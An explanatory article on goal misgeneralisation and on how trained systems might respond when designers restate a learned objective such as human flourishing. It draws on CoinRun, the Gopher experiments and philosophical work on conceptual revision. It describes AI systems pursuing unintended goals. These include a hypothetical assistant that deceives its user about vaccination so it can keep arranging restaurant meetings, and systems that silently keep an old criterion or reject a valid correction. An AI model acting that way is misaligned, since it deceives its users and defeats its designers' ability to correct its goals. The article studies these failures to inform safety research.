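# Goal misgeneralisation when a learned objective is reformulated

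## Learned objectives and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. The term dates from 2022. Researchers have studied the failure mostly in video games and other small environments, where the intended goal stays the same and the surroundings change.

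A less studied version of the problem arises when people change how they describe the goal. Suppose designers teach a system to promote human flourishing by showing it thousands of cases that people have judged, and later give it a better account of what flourishing is. The system may keep applying its old test under the new words, fail to connect the new words with whatever it pursues, or reject the new account as incoherent. No established research programme covers this problem as a whole. Work on goal misgeneralisation is a natural place to start because it shows that a system can learn the wrong goal from entirely correct examples, but none of the experiments below involves restating a goal after training.

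An *objective* is whatever a system's behaviour aims at. The intended objective is the one the designers have in mind, and the learned objective is the one training produces. In reinforcement learning, designers write a *reward*, a rule that gives a number to what the system does, instead of writing the objective into the system. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The *training distribution* is the range of situations, with their relative frequencies, from which the training examples come. Situations outside it are "out of distribution".

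### Why the same examples fit several goals

Training searches for a setting of the parameters that scores well on the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that two settings can both score well on that data but give different outputs on other inputs, so the training score is not enough to choose between them.

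Their simplest illustration is a flight-booking assistant that learns from the past choices of a user, Alice. Alice's real preferences give a flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 if it leaves at night. The assistant looks for any set of weights that reproduces her choices. In one training case she takes the first of these three flights:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night? | Score on Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score on other weights (+1, −5, +2) |
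|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

The weights in the last column describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night. Yet an assistant using them picks the same flight as Alice in both training cases. Alice's record is accurate, but both times she took the only non-stop flight on offer, so her dislike of stops hid her other preferences. Given a new list of flights, the assistant books the one Alice would like least.

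*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021; ICML 2022) describes a maze experiment that produces the same ambiguity in a trained network. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The goals "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" fit the training equally well. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

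If the training data do not determine which goal a system learns, the result depends partly on chance and partly on the system's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy (a goal correlated with the intended one in training) instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to learn or can be achieved more often along the way.

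Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the training data contain the information needed to distinguish the intended goal from others. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Only apples earned reward, and collisions with monsters were penalised. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster early on and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though it had eaten apples in training and had never been rewarded for a shield.

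The same reasoning applies to concepts such as "flourishing". A system's *learned criterion* for a concept is the test it in effect uses to decide whether the concept applies. If every flourishing person in the examples also reports being content, a test for contentment fits the examples just as well as a test for flourishing.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

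Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin, having learned something close to "move right".

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often because the coin tends to lie on its route, so raw success rates can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication that shares the game's name, reports that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper gives better avoidance of monsters and lava as a plausible explanation for the small difference, and reports that the agent was seen carrying on past the coin. In Shah and colleagues' own version of the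 experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the training levels. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. So the failure is easy to prevent if designers know which two features always occur together in their training examples. Shah and colleagues think the difficulty lies in anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before a system goes into use.

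A further result makes it harder to say that the CoinRun agent has a single learned objective. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor's objective had matched the critic's, the actor would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it had learned a proxy for the critic's objective, which was itself a proxy for the coin.

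### Two definitions, and two failures that look similar

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. Designers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and some aspect of the environment then changes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′, which they call the behavioural objective.

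The researchers propose a test for whether a system appears to optimise a goal. Let τ be a record of what the system did. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record if it came from an agent with some goal, averaged over possible goals and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule for acting with no goal, averaged over possible rules in the same way. The system misgeneralises its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The researchers tried the method in a small grid, using records they constructed for the purpose. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralising record came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a record of plain incompetence. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down.

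Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. They call a system *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, and call its behaviour *consistent with* a goal if the system can be viewed as already doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The first condition is not in Langosco and colleagues' definition. Neither definition requires the system to contain an inner representation of a goal, which makes both easier to apply but, as discussed later, incomplete.

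Plain loss of competence is an example of neither. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues cause it in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the image the agent receives. Shah and colleagues cause it in a different game by flipping the agent's view upside down, after which the agent gets stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much worse than a stuck agent, which achieves nothing.

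*Specification gaming* is the other closely related failure. Here the reward itself is faulty, and the system scores well by doing something undesirable. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by the reward during the failure, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralisation, because the misgeneralising system is pursuing a different goal. The designers of CoinRun rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so running past it to the wall was goal misgeneralisation. It would have been specification gaming if they had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall.

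It can be hard to tell whether a model has misgeneralised its goal or learned from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the goal "give an informative answer" because nearly all its training questions were innocent. They leave open the possibility that the feedback was at fault, since OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first and the raters may have preferred answers like that one.

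The clearer language-model example in "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the model asks for the unknown values before it answers. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

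Gopher's prompt also included an explicit instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but Gopher followed the pattern in the ten examples instead. This is some evidence that a pattern in the examples can override a verbal statement of a goal. It applies only partly to restated goals, because the instruction was there from the start and did not revise an earlier goal, and the "training" consisted of ten dialogues in a prompt.

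Shah and colleagues come closest to describing a restated goal in an invented example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social meetings, which take place in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows what she prefers, but its learned goal is to arrange meetings in restaurants, so it tries to persuade her to go to one and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. That goal had matched Alice's wishes until the pandemic. The example provides no evidence that real systems behave this way, but it describes a system that understands a new request and treats it as an obstacle.

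Both papers are now dated. Their agents were small networks in simple games, and newer models have long been more capable than Gopher. The papers showed that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they did not measure how often it does, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it. Later experiments on how goals generalise use more capable language models.

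### A formal definition from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more exact definition. Their subject is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about matters its developers cannot check. The definition itself is general. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M* | A causal model of the environment: its variables and how they influence one another |
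| σ | One distribution of situations, which the theory treats as a change in how some of the variables behave |
| I | The set of all such distributions for M* |
| S, S̃ | The distributions used in training, and the new ones |
| π | A policy: a rule that takes what the agent observes and gives its decisions |
| Γ | The agent, understood as a map that returns a policy Γ(σ) for each σ |
| U, Ũ | The training objective, and some other objective |

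An agent is *robustly capable* on S with respect to U if, for every σ in S, the policy Γ(σ) achieves the highest expected U that any policy could. A policy is *very suboptimal* if its expected U falls far below that maximum. An agent then misgeneralises its goal on S̃ if

1. it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and
2. it is robustly capable on S̃ with respect to some other objective Ũ, while its policies there are very suboptimal with respect to U.

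In CoinRun, S is the set of levels with the coin at the end, and S̃ is the set with the coin elsewhere. U counts the coins collected, and Ũ rewards reaching the right-hand end. CoinRun fits the definition only approximately, because the definition requires perfect play and real agents sometimes fall into the lava.

This precision allows a short proof. An environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both objectives have the same best policies on every distribution in S. Suppose that an environment is ambiguous in this way, and that on some distribution outside S every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that plays perfectly for Ũ everywhere also plays perfectly for U on S, so it performs perfectly in training. A training method that may return any agent with perfect training performance may therefore return this one, which will do very badly at U on the distribution outside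 S. The proof shows only that this *may* happen. It assumes that the training method does not favour one agent over another that does equally well in training, so it does not apply to a method that reliably favours the intended goal.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to systems that learn from human judgements. Consider a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The objectives "label the code accurately" and "predict the engineer's verdict" fit those verdicts equally well, but they produce different labels for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Similarly, a system trained on people's judgements about flourishing may have learned about flourishing or about the judges, and the two would give different answers under a new account of flourishing that the judges never held.

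Another reason the proof does not cover restated goals is that Friedl and colleagues assume the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. A new account of flourishing may well introduce variables the system does not have.

### Soares's objection to the word

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2023 post titled *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term conflates two problems. He describes two systems that both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles in training. The first pursues a faulty concept of happiness, which matches ours in everyday cases but not in extreme ones. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a cell and supplies them with opiates. The second has a mixture of other drives, including drives for energy and memory, which happened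 to balance out as kindness in training, but it never pursued happiness under any concept. When it has more power and its surroundings change, the balance shifts and its behaviour no longer promotes happiness.

Soares finds "misgeneralisation" misleading for both systems, and more so for the second, because a system can only extend a concept wrongly if it was pursuing that concept. He compares the second system to primates, which evolution selected for leaving descendants and which later invented condoms. The primates were not pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they did not extend one wrongly. The two problems also need different remedies. Designers must make the first system's concept match their own in extreme cases, and must get the second system to pursue any single concept at all.

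Readers disputed this for different reasons. One defended "misgeneralisation" as a neutral description, since a system is trained in some situations and acts in others, and "mis" means only that the programmer considers the result wrong. A co-author of the CoinRun paper argued that the first system is not a case of goal misgeneralisation. On this view, if the reward was for making people happy, and people on opiates are happy, then the system is doing well on its reward and the designers specified the wrong thing. Another reader doubted that the two cases differ in kind, since one faulty goal and a thousand small ones are all wrong goals.

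The co-author's reply is right about the definition, but it depends on whether a drugged prisoner counts as happy. As another commenter noticed, that is a question about the concept of happiness. The first system has satisfied a badly chosen reward on one account of happiness, but has missed the goal on a richer one. Revising the concept can therefore change which failure has occurred, even if the system's behaviour stays exactly the same. The doubt about a difference in kind is also partly justified, because no sharp line separates a messy concept from a bundle of drives, but even a difference of degree has consequences when goals are restated.

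If a system of Soares's first kind is trained on flourishing, a concept roughly like ours guides its behaviour. A new account of flourishing that excludes drugged contentment can correct that concept, provided the system connects the new wording to it. A system of the second kind has no such concept guiding its behaviour. It might have one tendency to offer encouragement and another to prolong conversations, which together look like concern for people's lives in the training cases. The new account corrects neither tendency, because neither is about flourishing. This is an inference from Soares's distinction, not an experimental finding, but the CoinRun agent comes close to the second kind. It learned to run to the right, so a better definition of "coin" would not correct its behaviour.

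A system that understands a word may not pursue what the word means. Soares stresses that a capable AI will probably understand what people mean by "happiness", and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue that concept. A language model can learn the meaning of "flourishing" from text while other parts of its training shape its behaviour. Designers who check a restatement by asking the system to explain the new account could therefore get the same good explanation whether or not the system pursues what the account describes.

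## Kinds of reformulation and the ways a system can respond

A *reformulation* is any restatement of an objective or concept. Some reformulations should leave a system's behaviour unchanged, and others should reverse some of its judgements, so a response that is right for one reformulation can be wrong for another.

A *rewording* changes how an objective is expressed but not its content. Designers who trained a system to help people flourish might later write "help people's lives go well", or translate the instruction into French. A system that keeps applying its old criterion still does what they wanted. It can be hard to tell whether a change of words also changes the content. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry warns that "flourishing", which looks like a synonym for "well-being", might tilt an account of human well-being towards natural teleology,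 the idea that living things have purposes by nature.

A *redefinition* stipulates a new meaning for a familiar word in a given context. For example, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) specifies that, within the paper, a person flourishes to the extent that every aspect of their life is good, including their surroundings. Such a stipulation may be more or less useful, but it cannot be mistaken about flourishing, and it does not apply outside its context.

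Language models can already follow instructions that redefine ordinary words. In an experiment in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model was told that "letter" means "mouse" and had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. Following a rule about words is a much smaller change than pursuing a different goal.

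A *conceptual revision* is a new account of what a concept was about all along, and it may change the verdict on some cases. If designers who once took flourishing to be contentment now conclude that it was always about what people are able to do and be, they are admitting that some of their old verdicts were wrong. A revision that stays on the same subject and has good reasons behind it is a *valid reinterpretation*.

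A statement's wording does not always show whether it is a stipulation or a conceptual revision. Ruan and colleagues' sentence is a stipulation in their paper, but it would be a conceptual revision if someone presented it as the truth about flourishing. A system that mistakes a revision for a stipulation may use the new meaning for one conversation and then return to the old one.

An *ontology change* replaces the categories in a system's world model, its internal description of its surroundings. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that neuroscientists are moving towards defining flourishing as a set of brain states and dynamics. A system that came to describe people entirely in those terms would have no category for a friendship or a career, so it would have to work out which patterns of brain activity, if any, correspond to the things its goal was about.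 An ontology change need not alter any verdict, although in practice it may well come with a conceptual revision.

### Accounts of flourishing

Philosophers mostly discuss flourishing as "well-being", meaning what is ultimately good for a person and not just useful to them. They have several competing accounts of it, so flourishing could realistically be redefined later. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support flourishing, but they also want individuals and communities to choose their own conception of it, so a system built on their plan would encounter many accounts.

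The simplest account identifies flourishing with felt satisfaction. Hedonism, its classic form, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In the standard objection, Robert Nozick imagines a machine that gives a person whatever experiences they value most, for life, without their knowing they are on it. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, so they must care about something besides experience.

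On a second account, a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one, so this account explains what is wrong with the experience machine. It has more trouble with desires based on a narrow view of the alternatives. The Stanford entry describes an orphan raised as a monk who can leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he chooses to stay, though he might have been better off outside.

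According to objective-list accounts, some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid account, in which the listed goods count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

Sen and Nussbaum's account concerns what people are able to do and be. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) calls the living conditions a person can achieve, such as being well nourished, *functionings*, and the ability to achieve them *capabilities*. He compares two poor men. One buys and eats more food but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that resources are the wrong thing to measure, since the man with more food does not have the higher standard of living. Sen was writing about the standard of living, but his approach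 has since become a general way of thinking about well-being.

A capability has to be a real option. The encyclopedia's entry on *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the formal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport.

The account also needs a list of the capabilities that matter, since few people think that society should guarantee everyone an equal ability to play basketball. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues for a definite but revisable list and criticises Sen for his reluctance to commit to one. If designers told a system only that flourishing consists in capabilities, they would leave most of its verdicts undetermined.

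Different accounts can also imply the same verdict in every case. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both hold that pleasurable experiences make a life good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. Changing a system's view from one to the other would be a conceptual revision, but we couldn't tell from its verdicts whether the revision had worked.

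### People who are content with deprivation

Accounts of flourishing differ most clearly over *adaptive preferences*, the preferences of people who have adjusted to bad circumstances. Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that such a person is doing well just because he is satisfied. The desire account has much the same problem, because people with no hope of more may "have the courage to desire little", and fulfilling those few desires is no great success.

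In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum reports talking to severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their condition and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards their discontent rose sharply, and they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum says the women were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back, but a system that measured flourishing by complaints would have counted the programme as a setback.

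The obvious objection is that it is paternalistic for outsiders to tell these women what is good for them. Nussbaum takes this seriously and rejects the view that people's actual desires are irrelevant to what is good. She answers in part that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. She also argues that tradition and intimidation can weaken even the desire for basic liberties, so never questioning people's preferences may serve democracy badly.

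Adaptation may also be a problem for capability accounts. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that some versions of the approach amount to a desire account, so they may have the same problem. This could happen, for example, if people's desires determined which capabilities count.

These cases are strong reasons to revise an account based on satisfaction. But a determined hedonist can still hold that the contented poor are doing well and that our intuitions are wrong, so a system that resists the revision is not necessarily confused.

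### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, each person has two yes/no features. S is 1 if the person reports being satisfied with life, and C is 1 if the person has real options. A system learns to recognise flourishing from only two kinds of people. The designers correctly label those with both features, (1,1), as flourishing and those with neither, (0,0), as not flourishing.

A rule assigns a verdict to each of the four combinations of S and C. Training fixes two of these verdicts and leaves the other two open, so exactly four rules fit the training data. They differ in their verdicts on Ana, who is satisfied but has few real options, and Ben, who has plenty of options but is dissatisfied.

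| Rule for "flourishing" | (1,1) | (0,0) | Ana (1,0) | Ben (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no | yes |
| S and C | yes | no | no | no |
| S or C | yes | no | yes | yes |

Ana is a simplified version of Sen's contented poor man. Somebody might hold any of the four rules. Rule S is a crude version of the satisfaction account. "S and C" resembles the hybrid accounts and is close to a safeguard proposed by Ruan and colleagues, that gains in one part of life must not hide serious losses in another. The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of features. With a third yes/no feature, such as whether the person's desires are fulfilled, 64 rules would fit if training still included only people with every feature or none.

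Suppose the system has learned S and now advises a charity on how to help people flourish. Its designers tell it that flourishing consists in having real options (C), and give Sen's reasons. This restatement is cruder than Sen's own view, which counts happiness as one valuable thing among others, but assume it is a valid reinterpretation. The system can respond in four ways.

The goal *carries over* if the system now uses C wherever it used S, in both its answers and its recommendations. Such a system classifies Ana as not flourishing and Ben as flourishing, and advises the charity to pay for Ana's schooling.

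The system may instead *apply the old criterion under the new words*. It treats "has real options" as another name for the criterion it already used. When asked about Ana, it says she has real options and cites her satisfaction with the ones she has. It still advises the charity to keep her satisfied.

In another case, *the new words do not activate the goal*. The system understands the new account and can apply it to Ana correctly, but this does not affect what it pursues. It answers that she has few options and so is not flourishing in the new sense, then recommends whatever will keep her content. If an instruction contains only the new words, the system may treat it as an unrelated task or do very little.

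The last response is *rejection*, in which the system explicitly judges that the new formulation is contradictory, meaningless or about something else. Under rule S, no one can be satisfied without flourishing, so the system may call the new account a contradiction. Or it may object that the designers have changed the subject from flourishing to freedom. Rejection is the correct response to a confused restatement, and is a failure only when the reinterpretation is valid.

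A *silent failure* occurs when a system does not apply the reformulated objective and neither its answer nor its stated confidence reveals this. This can happen when the system applies the old criterion under the new wording, or when it does not connect the new wording with the goal. If the system rejects the reformulation, the failure is visible.

### Telling the responses apart

Cases like those in training cannot distinguish the responses. S and C give the same verdict on everybody who has both features and everybody who has neither, so the system's verdicts on these people will be right whether it has adopted the new account, misread it or rejected it. A thousand more people of the same two kinds would not help. The designers need people like Ana and Ben, and they need to ask more than one question about them. For Ana, the typical results would be:

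| Response | Does Ana have real options? | Is she flourishing on the new account? | Advice to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal carries over | No | No | Widen her options |
| Old criterion under the new words | Yes | Yes | Keep her satisfied |
| New words do not bring the goal to bear | No | No | Keep her satisfied |
| Rejection | No | Disputes the account | Keep her satisfied |

The designers can tell whether a system has adopted the new goal or merely understands it only by looking at its advice, so they have to examine what it recommends when the two accounts imply different actions. Even then, one good recommendation is weak evidence if the system could tell that it was being tested.

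Testing the system on Ana's case alone is not enough, because a system that has moved only from S to "S and C" also judges her correctly. That system would wrongly judge that Ben is not flourishing, when under the new account he is. The designers should also test the system before they restate the goal, because a system that happened to learn C in training would judge every case correctly afterwards without having responded to the restatement.

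A bad restatement makes a useful control. If the designers announce that flourishing consists in owning a boat, and the system adopts this as readily as it adopted C, it is probably accepting each new account just because the designers gave it. Its acceptance of C would then not be evidence that it had recognised a better account of the same thing.

### The missing experiment

A direct experiment would train a system on a value concept, give it a well-supported revision of that concept and measure how often it rejects the revision. Two searches of recent preprints, up to October 2026, found no such experiment, but this was a small search and one may exist. The nearest work covers separate parts of the problem.

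Model editing directly changes a model's concepts or judgements. *CounterMoral* (2026) is a test set for editing moral judgements. One edit changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) describes ConceptEdit, 2024 work by Wang and colleagues that edits the definition of a concept and examines the effect on a model's knowledge of particular instances. This is close to testing whether a new account of flourishing changes the verdict on Ana. But an edit gives the model no reasons, so these methods cannot show whether good reasons would have led to the same change.

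*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) follows a predictor through twelve revisions that switch back and forth among four definitions of a concept. When the predictor was fully retrained each time, the total work grew almost in proportion to the number of revisions. Reusing stored versions reduced the work of returning to an old definition. The experiment measures the work needed to keep up with a changing concept, and the predictor has no way to dispute a change.

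Language models can also write and criticise accounts of concepts. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), they proposed definitions of ideas such as lying, consent and forgiveness, attacked them with counterexamples and repaired them. The definitions did not always stabilise. Definitions of an expert gained and lost a requirement to understand principles about four times in each series of repairs, whereas definitions of forgiveness kept the requirement to give up resentment in almost every series. Designers who let a model draft their new account of flourishing might therefore get a different account after each round of criticism. However, the models had not learned to pursue any of these definitions as goals.

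*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest to measuring rejection. Its experiments presented language models with moral views that differed from their own and recorded how far their judgements moved. The models were much less willing to adopt views beyond a certain distance from their own, though newer models tended to accept a wider range. This pattern may be specific to moral judgement, since three of the four models showed no significant linear effect of distance in a check designed to test that. Models might likewise resist a new account of flourishing more strongly the more verdicts it overturns. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they offered rival opinions on dilemmas rather than a better account of a concept the models already used, and a model can decline to adopt an opinion without finding it incoherent.

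## When a new account of a concept is still about the same thing

A system that learned to equate flourishing with satisfaction may treat its designers' new account, which is about people's options, as a change of subject. Whether that is correct depends on *topic continuity*, which a revised concept has if it is still about the same subject as the old one. Philosophers have debated this since the 1960s, lately in a field called *conceptual engineering*, which studies how to assess and improve concepts. Their arguments concern human speakers, so they cannot show how a trained system will react to a restatement, but they help to settle which reaction would be correct.

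### Carnap's fish

The debate began with *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact and fruitful one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap illustrated it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) with the example of fish. People once used "fish" for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis*. It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills all their lives. These animals have much more in common than water-dwelling animals as a whole, so zoologists can make many more general statements about them.

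Carnap wanted a replacement concept to be similar enough to the old one to take its place for the purposes at hand. He also wanted it to be exact, and fruitful in the sense of supporting many general laws. Among candidates that met these requirements well, he preferred the simplest. The similarity requirement permits "considerable differences", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, so an explication of "fish" may exclude whales. Carnap's own explications often use logic or mathematics, but Brun (2016) points out that he did not regard formal methods as essential. A new account of flourishing in plain words could therefore qualify as an explication.

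These criteria suit scientific concepts better than values. A questionnaire can measure satisfaction, but deciding whether someone has a *real* option takes judgement. Exactness and simplicity therefore favour the satisfaction account of flourishing over the options account. Someone who prefers the options account has to argue that it is a better guide to helping people, which Carnap's fruitfulness does not cover because it is about laws.

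Carnap also acknowledged that explication changes a language. In his view, zoologists who stopped calling whales fish were adopting a new rule for the word "fish" in response to discoveries about animals, not correcting a factual mistake.

### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson attacked the method in a 1963 essay, arguing that an exact scientific substitute does not help someone who wants to understand an everyday concept. He compared offering one to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. To offer the substitute as a solution, he wrote, is "to change the subject".

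Later philosophers extended the objection to any revision of a concept. In its general form, it runs:

1. A revision gives a word a new meaning, so the word now picks out different things.
2. People who asked a question with the old word were asking about the old things.
3. An answer that uses the new meaning is about the new things, so it leaves the old question unanswered.
4. The reviser has therefore changed the subject.

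Suppose a charity asks whether Ana, who is satisfied but has few real options, is flourishing. If "flourishing" means satisfaction, the answer is yes. The designers now answer no, but they mean that she lacks options, which the charity did not ask and may already know. Their answer only seems to contradict the earlier one.

One can accept the whole argument without being troubled by it, because changing the subject is sometimes a good idea. Kocurek's *What Topic Continuity Problem?* lists several philosophers who hold this view. It is little help to designers who claim to be explaining an existing goal. If they have changed the subject, they have given the system a new goal, which they need to justify separately.

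*On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that the usual summary is unfair to Strawson and that his full critique survives the existing replies. The replies below answer the general objection but may not answer his full critique.

### Understanding the old meaning better

A revised account of a concept can change some judgments about what the concept covers without giving the word a new meaning. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes *epistemic amelioration*, in which people better understand what their word already picks out, from *semantic amelioration*, in which they change what it picks out. Haslanger assumes *externalism*, the view that what a word picks out depends on the world and on shared practice as well as on what a speaker has in mind. On this view, Aristotle could think about water without knowing any chemistry,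 and a chemist who thinks about H2O is thinking about the same stuff.

Her longer example is a visitor to the United States called Asha. She admires the pink flowers of trees called redbuds each spring in Massachusetts, and sits in the shade of a tree called a spicewood each summer in Kentucky. Then she learns that they are the same species. Some of her judgments change, since she must now count the leafy tree in Kentucky as a redbud. But neither word has changed its meaning, because Asha had simply been wrong about which species "spicewood" refers to.

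The revision of flourishing could be like this. If "flourishing" referred all along to something that requires real options, people who called Ana flourishing were mistaken, and the designers are now answering the old question correctly.

However, something must make it true that the word referred to this all along. For the trees, it is the species, but it is less clear what it would be for values. Haslanger imagines a breed that everyone has always called a dog but that turns out to belong to another species. She assumes that this shared use helps to determine what "dog" means, so excluding the breed would change the meaning. The same reasoning would apply to "flourishing" if everyone had always called people like Ana flourishing. But philosophers have long disagreed about such people, which makes it easier to argue that the word never simply meant satisfaction.

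A trained system is in a different position from Asha. Its designers may always have meant "flourishing" in a sense that excluded people like Ana, but nothing in the training data conveyed this. If so, the restatement corrects the system's criterion without changing what the designers meant.

### Topics that outlast a meaning

Even when the meaning clearly changes, Strawson's objection needs the further assumption that an answer about the new things cannot address the old question. Haslanger's counterexample is the metre. Scientists have fixed its length at least six times since 1798, using different devices, to make the unit more stable, precise and useful. Some of the adjustments were tiny, but they altered which objects are exactly a metre long. It is natural to describe this as improving one concept, because the later standards did the same job better.

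Haslanger concedes that the metre is an easy case, since people stipulated its length for a known purpose. Her harder example is marriage. She tells a story, without insisting that it is accurate, in which "marriage" once applied only to couples of a man and a woman. Same-sex couples then began to fill some of the same social roles, and people extended the word to them. She holds that this is still the same concept because it keeps its place in the social system.

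This makes continuity depend on function, and a thing's function depends on which system we are interested in. Bees function as pollinators in corn production and as producers in honey production. Marriage has different functions in law, religion and social life, so someone concerned with its religious function might say that the extension changed the subject. Haslanger deliberately offers no rule for such decisions and treats them as matters of judgement.

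In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, a set of replies to critics of his book *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen holds that people can go on discussing the same topic even when a word comes to pick out different things. His account does not rely on a shared function. Suppose one speaker uses "family" only for households with a married couple, and another also includes unmarried couples. The first says that every family includes a married couple, and the second denies it. Each statement is true in its speaker's sense of the word, yet we would naturally report that the two disagree about families. Cappelen takes such reports as evidence that the topic is the same.

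*Changing the Subject* (Sundell 2020) accepts this as a reply to an everyday version of Strawson's objection but not to a theoretical one. As Cappelen reconstructs the criticism, a theorist who knows that the speakers' words pick out different things wants to know *why* the speakers count as disagreeing, and the fact that we ordinarily say they disagree does not explain this.

Cappelen answers that Sundell is looking for the wrong sort of explanation. A tree or a society remains the same thing over time because its stages are causally connected, and it needs no unchanging ingredient. A topic likewise persists through a connected history of use. Whether two people share a topic also depends partly on what happens in their conversation and partly on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. Cappelen denies that function could be the unchanging ingredient, because people sometimes revise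 a concept specifically to change its function.

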